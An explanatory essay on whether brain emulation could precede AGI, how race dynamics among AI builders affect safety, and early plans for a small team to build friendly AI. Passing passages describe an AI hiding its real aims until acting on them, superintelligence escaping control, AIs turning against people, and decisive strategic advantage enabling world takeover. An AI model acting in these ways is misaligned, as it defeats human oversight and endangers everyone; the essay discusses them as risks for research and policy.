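The worm C. elegans is the usual argument against optimism about brain emulation, because researchers have had its connectome, the wiring diagram of its neurons, since 1986 and still cannot emulate it. A crawling worm twists and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the neurons, so nobody has recorded all 300 at once. The connectome is also incomplete as a guide to how signals travel. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict,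 because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The most advanced worm model can reproduce the animal's zigzag crawl, but it cannot learn because the strengths of its synapses never change.

The fly gives more reason for hope. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons using the fly's wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until simulated sugar on the taste neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were right. This suggests that wiring alone can explain a good deal of simple behaviour. But Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during these tests, and that the model did not reproduce flight, learning, social behaviour or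 song.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China used about 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one member's brain, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show single cells. The simulation shows that computers can handle that many simplified neurons, but it is not an emulation of that team member's brain.

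### Scanning a human brain

To map a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one picture to the next, and people correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 pictures, so even a very low error rate per picture can result in the fibre being connected to the wrong cell.

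Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to photograph a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would need roughly 190,000 microscope-years. The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation uses this figure, but describes the mouse scan as already done. The scan is only a projection, and the memo later notes that no mouse connectome exists. The calculation is still a reasonable guide to the size of the job. Another estimate in the 2025 survey is that scanning a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes ten years.

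Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, stretching the tissue, sometimes to 20 times its original width or more, so that synapses become visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain particular proteins, which helps them work out what each synapse does. The best demonstration so far imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. But the demonstration used a standard microscope, and much faster ones exist. The memo's author thinks faster optics could reduce the requirement to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. Nobody has yet combined that speed with enough resolution to trace every neuron.

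Checking the tracing used to look even harder than taking the pictures. For the cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that learns what real neurons look like and rejects implausible connections. Schons reports that it reduces human checking about 80-fold. If it worked as well on human tissue, checking a whole brain would still be a year's work for about 2 million people. He expects further progress to automate nearly all of it soon.

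These estimates have changed quickly. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that checking a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons remembers finding brain emulation absurd when he read the report. Three years later he saw a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He expects a first human connectome to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, far above the memo's estimate, mainly because the memo assumes a much better microscope.

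### Learning how neurons change

A perfect scan would show the brain at only one moment. To simulate its activity from there, researchers need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how those responses alter the neuron. According to the memo, the first problem is probably manageable, because scientists have known and tested the basic equations for decades. The second is harder. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain adds and removes them over days. These slower changes depend on genes, hormones, sleep and many molecular processes that current models mostly leave out.

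An emulation without the slower changes might hold a sensible conversation for a minute, but it could not remember the conversation the next day or learn a new branch of mathematics. Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research, thinks a human copy that worked for only a minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model. The slower changes therefore matter most for research on friendly AI, but they are the part of the problem that researchers understand least.

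Scans that show every synapse require a dead brain, so researchers can't use them to learn the rules by watching synapses change. Optical recordings from living mice can pick out single neurons only in the outer 1–1.5 millimetres of the brain, because tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure predicts activity in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to mammals. Some evidence suggests this could work. In one part of the mouse brain, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But an emulation would need many other properties too, and this finding doesn't show how the strength will change.

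The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, preserving them at set times and examining their molecules. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5–10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, however much money is available. Most of this work would only have to be done once, because people differ mainly in their wiring. A second emulation would need a new scan but could reuse most of the rules.

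### What it would cost to run one

The human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, and a computer emulating it would have to store the state of each one. According to the memo, memory is the main limit, more than calculation speed. Its central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 10,000 to 40,000), a type widely used for AI. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour to run.

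That estimate is not particularly pessimistic, because it assumes that the program would save work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrived, and save memory by deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that an emulation would behave normally without them. Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips, but for a model with the simplest possible neurons, and he expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

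The same arithmetic limits the speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any chip can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons, and the calculations for one step would take around 11 microseconds.

| Speed compared with a person | Time available for each step |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds |
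| 5× | 20 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds |
| 100× | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds |

At five times human speed, the chips have 9 microseconds left to exchange signals. At ten times, they cannot finish the calculations in time. Cost is part of what sets the limit at five, since a project could pay more per hour to spread the brain over more chips. But at 100 times human speed, each step of the simulation would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. Going faster than that would require a different kind of hardware.

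This is why a four-year lead would give each emulated researcher only about 20 subjective years, rather than the 4,000 that Salamon and Shulman hoped for. Running one researcher for those four years would cost about $1.4 billion. A project could run more researchers in parallel, but that would not help with work that has to be done in sequence, which was the reason for wanting speed.

There would also be few emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026. One per cent of those could run about 20 emulations. The chips needed for a single emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Emulations would therefore be a very expensive way to do ordinary research, worth running only for work that had to come from a human mind. Better chips would make both emulations and AI models cheaper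 to run.

### When could emulation arrive?

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. These estimates are for a generic human brain, assembled from data on many people. Emulating a particular person of proven good character would take even longer.

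In 2023 Steven Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope for" connectomes of whole human brains in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer at a Princeton laboratory that had just mapped the fly brain replied that even a mouse connectome within about ten years would be somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human connectome in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short. Emulating a brain takes much longer than mapping its connectome, as the worm shows.

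Jack Clark forecast that an AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, about 20 years before Schons's date for a human emulation. Even if Clark's date is ten years too early, AI would still come first. People who worried about AI had long suspected this. Byrnes cites a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, as an example of the common view that developing emulation before AGI was desirable but unrealistic.

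More money might allow brain emulation to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and the memo puts annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. Emulation would arrive sooner if it received money on that scale, but nobody has proposed spending nearly that much. Some steps would still be slow. It would be reckless to scan a volunteer before testing the method on complete mouse brains, because researchers could not scan the same person again if the first scan had recorded the wrong information.

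The other possibility is that AI itself would complete the work on emulation. In the memo's scenario, AGI arrives tomorrow and people use it to build an emulation. The AI could take over the tracing and design better experiments, but neurons would still need months to mature, tests on mice would take several more, and preparing a human brain would take weeks even before the scan. The project would take about six months if everything worked the first time and it spent some $10 billion, though more than a year is more realistic. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up every part of such a long chain of physical work.

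Although a year is not long, people would depend on a very capable AI to build the emulation during that time, so they would already need an AI they could trust with the work. They would also need everyone else to refrain from building something more powerful in the meantime. Emulation could therefore help only if the world had halted AI development at that point.

### What partial success would give to AI developers

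The same technical difficulties create a second danger, which is that a failed attempt at emulation could speed up dangerous AI as well as waste money. Researchers will probably learn to reproduce some parts of the brain years before others, and an AI developer could build on those parts without the rest.

This is Benson-Tilsen's case against the research. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain contains methods of learning and thinking that present AI lacks.
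2. Some of those methods are easier to measure and copy than others, so a project will produce partial brain emulations before it produces a person.
3. AI developers can take a partial emulation, or the tools for making one, and use machine learning to fill in the missing parts.
4. They will train the result to be useful, which is much easier than making it human.
5. The research therefore speeds up dangerous AI until it succeeds completely, and most projects that make progress will stop somewhere short of that.

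He puts the harmful range between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems. Suppose a project has an accurate working model of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its learning, and plans to move on to monkeys and then people. Another group could take the same model, make it far larger, run it faster and train it to do research, none of which would give it a human conscience.

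Emulation researchers might be tempted to do something similar. If they could not discover how real neurons learn over days, they could train an artificial learning rule instead. The resulting emulation might resemble a particular person for half a minute, then become less like them as the artificial rule's influence grew. Each such substitution would make the emulation more capable but less human, and would show AI developers how to do the same.

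One answer would be to work in secret and publish nothing until a complete emulation was running, but Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for a project that would take many years and draw on several sciences. Researchers would leave for other jobs, and even the news that a method worked would help competitors. A project could also try to copy the brain without understanding it, but he points out that every proposal for making emulation practical depends on understanding some of the brain well enough to leave the rest out. Byrnes says that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. To run the game on a computer, a programmer has to work out what the circuits do.

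Byrnes therefore thinks brain-like AI will probably come before emulation in any case. Anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could more easily use that understanding to build an AI that doesn't copy a particular person. He adds that emulation might then take years more, because a particular person's memories may be hard to convert into a form that suits a computer.

Another objection, from a reader, was that AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from the brain, so a leak from an emulation project would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would also defeat the purpose of emulation. The plan is for an emulated person to make themselves more intelligent and then stop dangerous AI, but that person will have no advantage unless human brains can do something important that AI still cannot. If they can, a project will have put that ability into a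 computer some time before it has a complete person.

This is a strong argument against using emulation to overtake AI. It is weaker against emulation as a source of trustworthy people, who might be valuable as judges or overseers even if AI models were more capable. The argument also depends on partial emulations being easy to turn into useful AI. There is little evidence about that either way, though the virtual fly of 2024 has not obviously helped anyone build a better language model.

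Avoiding emulation research would not by itself keep the brain's methods out of AI, because some companies are now looking for those methods directly. Benson-Tilsen describes a company called Flourish, which has raised $500 million and wants to collect brain data to find the brain's "core algorithm". He says Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding. He takes their existence as evidence that someone would use partial results as soon as they appeared.

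### The dispute over connectomes

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that an organisation set on emulating a whole human would do more harm than good. But he is enthusiastic about one part of the work, mapping connectomes, which he expects to help alignment much more than it helps AI developers.

His reason depends on his view that the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that make people hungry, lonely or compassionate. A developer who copied only the learning regions would have a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the drives first, and the learning algorithms as long afterwards as possible.

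Byrnes thinks a wiring diagram suits that order. In the cortex, it mostly shows what an animal has already learned, much as the connection strengths in a trained AI model record the results of training but not the program that trained it. Scientists have also written tens of thousands of papers on the cortex, so another map would add little. The drives, however, seem to depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job and wiring. Byrnes estimates that researchers describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show how all of them connect and help researchers choose which to study first.

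Current technology gives this some support. Researchers can record from the cortex of living mice much more easily than from the hypothalamus, so research on brain activity tends to advance in the order Byrnes fears. Connectome researchers work on slices of dead tissue and can reach every depth equally well. But a map of a whole brain includes the cortex, and its makers could not easily publish the helpful part while hiding the rest. Byrnes also accepts that the map would not explain compassion by itself, and that someone would still need a good theory of what to look for.

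Benson-Tilsen is less sure that a connectome would do harm than that emulation would, and he defers to Byrnes on much of the neuroscience. His main objection comes from the history of AI safety. People have repeatedly accepted a small acceleration in the hope of a large gain in safety, and he thinks they mostly got the acceleration. Funders could not tell which of these trades were good. He compares them to buyers on a used-car lot who know there is probably a good car somewhere but cannot identify it, and would do better to shop elsewhere.

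Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He also thinks many safety researchers have fooled themselves about work that mainly advanced AI, but he wants people to examine each project's likely effects before rejecting it. He argues that no alignment research could meet a standard of zero risk, and cites as an example a paper on logical uncertainty that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the paper did not meet that standard and said it probably should not have been published.

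This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether people can delay AGI by much. Benson-Tilsen wants above all to delay it. He thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could push it back significantly, and that it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away in any case. He has little hope that anyone will solve alignment in the meantime. Byrnes thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. He considers a long halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely and wants to prepare for AGI instead. Even a small leak from neuroscience could use up some valuable time if there is a real chance of decades of delay, but without that chance, refusing to study human drives would sacrifice a possible solution and gain no delay in return.

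### How much would the research speed up AI?

The 2026 memo puts a number on the risk. Its author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two guesses. Neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Together these give

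0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021

or about 0.2 per cent of a year's progress, which is roughly 18 hours. With less favourable guesses the answer is about four days.

The first guess is based mainly on history. The idea of a neural network came from biology, and studies of vision influenced the networks that transformed image recognition. But neuroscience contributed nothing to the transformer, the scaling of language models or RLHF, and according to the memo, its contribution to AI over the last five years has been negligible.

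Benson-Tilsen would not accept this answer to his argument. He agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but he thinks this is because scientists do not yet understand enough of the brain for AI researchers to have much to borrow. His warning concerns a project that gets most of the way to a human emulation, and no project has come close. The memo does consider a 20 per cent chance in any decade that neuroscience suddenly supplies a missing idea and brings AGI forward by five years. This would raise the first guess from 3 per cent to 10, and the expected effect of $100 million would still be only two or three days. But this average combines a large chance of no effect with the small chance of losing years that worries Benson-Tilsen.

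The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. An investment of $100 million is unlikely to produce a dangerous partial emulation because it is unlikely to produce much of an emulation. The memo's estimate is less reassuring for a funder who expects the research to succeed.

The memo's author is against most of this spending anyway, because the benefit would be so small. A capable AI would soon redo much of what people had achieved before it, so $100 million spent now would bring emulation forward by only about nine days. Those nine days would matter only if the world had halted AI development to wait for emulations, and the halt happened to collapse during them. The memo puts the chance of that at about 0.3 per cent, given a halt. It gives a 1 per cent chance that the world will both halt AI and turn out to need emulations, and assumes that having them in time would then lower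 the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these,

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

so the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. All the inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out medicine and basic science, which are now Schons's main reasons for wanting brain emulation. He began his research hoping that it would make AI safer, and became less certain as he saw how fast AI was developing.

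## How does competition between builders change the risk?

If brain emulation is unlikely to come first, the outcome depends on the people who build AI. A builder with close rivals may have to choose between taking more care and staying ahead.

### Why coming first might matter

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its owner take over the world. As Katja Grace (2014) summarises his argument in *Superintelligence 7*, leading projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and such a lead could become decisive if progress were fast enough. A project with a three-month lead would be about 19 per cent more capable than its rival if AI ability doubled every year, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

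In a reply on the same page, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, so even at one doubling a month the team would need a lead of more than a year. One reader objected that a project might only have to overpower the world's armies, and another pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and local allies accounted for much of their success.

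Nuclear weapons make such a takeover harder. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Rivals might also act before the leader finished, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls preventive action.

Nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is achievable, but builders who believe it is have a reason to hurry. An ordinary commercial prize can have the same effect. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes two kinds of safety work that close competition rules out. The first kind takes time. If a control method needs six months of testing on the finished AI, a team with a three-month lead would lose its lead by testing. The second kind reduces the AI's performance. If the safe version runs a hundred times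 slower, a team with close rivals may feel unable to use it.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

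A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − d.
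2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. The second team values that success at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e).
4. The second team therefore undercuts the leader only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than d/e.
5. The leader can afford a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

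This agrees with the paper's formula. If the lead, d, is 0.3 and the enmity, e, is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. But if the teams are exactly level, d is zero and neither can maintain any safety, however slight their enmity, so better relations help only when one team is ahead.

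The paper also covers cases with more teams and cases where teams know less. The table applies the paper's formulas, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
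| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding more teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race to build AI is safest when no team knows how its progress compares with the others'. A team in that position only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. But if two teams know they are level, either can win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, so both keep cutting.

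The model also helps explain why belief in a decisive strategic advantage is dangerous. A team should have almost no enmity towards its rivals if it thinks a disaster would kill everyone and a rival's success would only cost it some profit, but its enmity should be high if it expects the winner to rule the world.

### What happens when the model is more realistic

In the 2013 model, the teams choose once, nobody regulates them, they share no safety research, and any safety precaution slows them down. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, one reader suggested that teams would need some safety for their systems to be effective at all.

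The model can allow for this if we assume that the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a builder down, because a less reliable AI would not work any better or be finished any sooner. A rival then gains nothing by going below 0.4. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.7 without losing the race, even when enmity is 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 30 per cent. This applies only to failures that make the AI less useful, and an AI that hid its real aims might work very well until it acted on them.

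Repeated choices can also make it possible for competing firms to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research, which both firms can use, advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

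Here is an example with invented figures. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same in every year that AI is ahead of it. The model then gives these results for two firms that start level:

| Yearly risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
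| Below 5% | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| 5% to 10% | They may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can hold back together, and racing regardless no longer pays |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Restraint works if each firm expects that, if it races, the other will immediately race too.

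The firms in this model care only about their own profits. They would race despite a 4 per cent yearly risk, which adds up to about one in three over ten years, a level most people would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took some account of the harm to society.

They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. Knowing that a rival is level is dangerous when firms make only one decision, but in a long race, learning quickly that a rival has sped up helps keep both firms slow. If firms can hide new models for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

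In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition matters. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the commercial prize.

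| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one pace for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff. For a laboratory racing on its own account, an extra month of delay has to remove 33 times as much risk to be worthwhile as it does under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a laboratory that overtakes another gains what the other loses, and the three together gain nothing.

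These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the importance of winning so that the laboratories in the model would race at that speed, so the model cannot show that real companies race this hard. It is more useful for comparing rules. If a regulator made every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would also put more computing power into capability. A rule on speed would reduce the risk much more. But the best rule for all laboratories leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt, and the calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

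Gan finds that the race would also end if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capability, because nobody could get ahead and so nobody would gain by rushing. Bostrom expected openness to intensify the race by bringing more competitors close to the leader. They disagree because Gan assumes that laboratories keep nothing back. He accepts that in practice laboratories publish late, keep some research secret and also inform foreign rivals when they publish, so Bostrom's warning is probably the better guide to partial openness.

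Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why a company might sincerely ask for regulation while it continues building. The model also suggests that if a firm could credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals would slow down too.

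### An experiment with people

All these models assume that builders calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They put participants in pairs and had them play as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.
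2. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round.
3. After the fifth round, and after every round that followed, there was a 20 per cent chance that the race would end.
4. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The more often that player had chosen unsafe development, the likelier this was, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

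Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, even though at 90 per cent a winner who had always chosen it would lose everything nine times out of ten. Their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance was confirmed.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Since the researchers found both patterns after the fact, another experiment should test them. The setback harmed only the winner, while an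 AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about how people treat a shared danger.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game, with up to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the game differently. Such simulations are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about companies.

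### How competition could make AI safer

Copying can spread caution as well as risk. In the experiment, people were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

Competition can also delay a release, because firms may wait to learn from one another's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms deciding when to release an AI that might be unsafe. If one goes first, the other can see what happens before releasing its own. The firms tend to rush at lower levels of risk and hold back at higher levels, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw its AI once it proves unsafe,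 which is reasonable for a faulty product but not for a superintelligence that has escaped control.

A more ambitious hope is that many AIs would keep one another in check. If one turned against people, others of similar ability could stop it. This works best if the AIs fail independently. If three AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of turning on people, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent. But if they share a hidden flaw, the chance is 10 per cent. Bostrom thinks a shared flaw is quite possible, especially if competitors build on the same published code. He adds that a balance between AIs need not benefit people, just as competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species of their time.

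Competition also makes it less likely that one group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate the rest. This argument holds even if competition makes accidents more likely. A single builder with a long lead would have time to be careful, but nobody else could make it share what it had built.

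Bostrom doubts that a world of many powerful AIs would stay peaceful without a state strong enough to enforce the law among them. He compares people in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which could hope to be safe only by siding with a stronger power.

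## Could a small dedicated team build it?

A builder without close rivals can take the time to be careful. The Singularity Institute hoped to be that builder, with a few very able people working out the theory and writing the first self-improving AI themselves.

### The institute's plan

The first version of the plan was more open. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a non-profit with one or two full-time programmers, growing to a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would write the core program in public, as they had written Linux, and businesses would pay to improve it because it helped them produce software. The non-profit would fund the first prototype and the last stage, a "seed AI" that would start below human intelligence and redesign itself until it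 was far above it.

He wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. At the time, he hoped to finish before the arrival of nanotechnology, which he thought could wipe out humanity in a war. He was prepared to oppose or evade laws against AI research, and to move the work to Australia or even China if American rules became too inconvenient.

Soon after the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note withdrawing much of this. The institute now planned to have a private research team build the AI in three stages, rather than develop it in the open. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The case for a small private team therefore rested on a technical guess that a good enough design could replace a great deal of labour and hardware. The part he dropped was the better forecast, since a large AI industry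 did grow up and writing software became one of its main uses.

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI, and it was worried about AI itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and three critics: Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with friendliness, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said the AI had to come from a project that had been extremely careful from the beginning, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement". He had never had much hope of handing safety results to a careless project shortly before it destroyed the world.

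Muehlhauser wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the problem, and found that they were easier to attract with mathematics than with strategy. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Muehlhauser hoped that early research would show which problems were too dangerous to discuss in public, and he counted information security among the enormous resources a real attempt would need. In an online exchange with Wei Dai that year, he called the chances of a non-profit building friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI "pretty slim", and said he thought MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere.

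### Does the builders' goodwill matter?

Customers seldom need to know whether an inventor is kind, because competitors limit what the inventor can charge and courts punish fraud. A builder's character matters much more if the builder gets so far ahead of others that nobody can restrain it. Hanson discussed this in *Friendly Teams*, a post from the 2008 debate between him, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He expected projects to stay fairly close together, so he had less reason than Yudkowsky to care who was in front.

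A few weeks later, Hanson separated two fears that people tended to confuse, that an AI's builders might be selfish and that they might mean well but lose control of it. Yudkowsky said the second was his main concern. Hanson answered that the trouble would then come from the most overconfident project leaders. If every project took the danger seriously, each would isolate its AI, test its values and go slowly enough to follow what was happening. Designing a friendly AI and publicizing the design might reduce overconfidence, but a prediction market, in which people bet on whether a project was safe, might do so better.

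This is a problem for the small team, because its own caution doesn't restrain a reckless competitor unless the team finishes first and can then stop the others. But Hanson's remedy assumes that a cautious project would know how to test an AI's values. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how, so he wanted a team to work on the theory.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky had already published the best-known criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in May 2012. He was then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded, and recommended against donating to the institute.

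Karnofsky's main objection applied even to a team that did everything it had promised. Even if many experts had checked the team's finished theory of friendliness, a single mistake in it could be fatal once the team switched on a superintelligence that pursued the resulting goal as effectively as it could. Nobody could have tested the theory beforehand. Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the driver. A very capable AI could likewise propose plans for people to accept or reject, and help them study safety before anyone built an AI that acted by itself.

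Yudkowsky replied that seeing a plan in advance gives people little protection if it is too complicated for them to check. Somebody would also have to make sure the tool searched for plans people would actually want, which brings back much of the original problem. Another weakness became obvious when companies moved within a few years from chatbots that answered questions to agents that carry out whole tasks, because agents save customers more work. Even so, Karnofsky was right that people could build useful AI well short of superintelligence and learn from it. Anthropic's use of AI agents in alignment research is close to what he had in mind.

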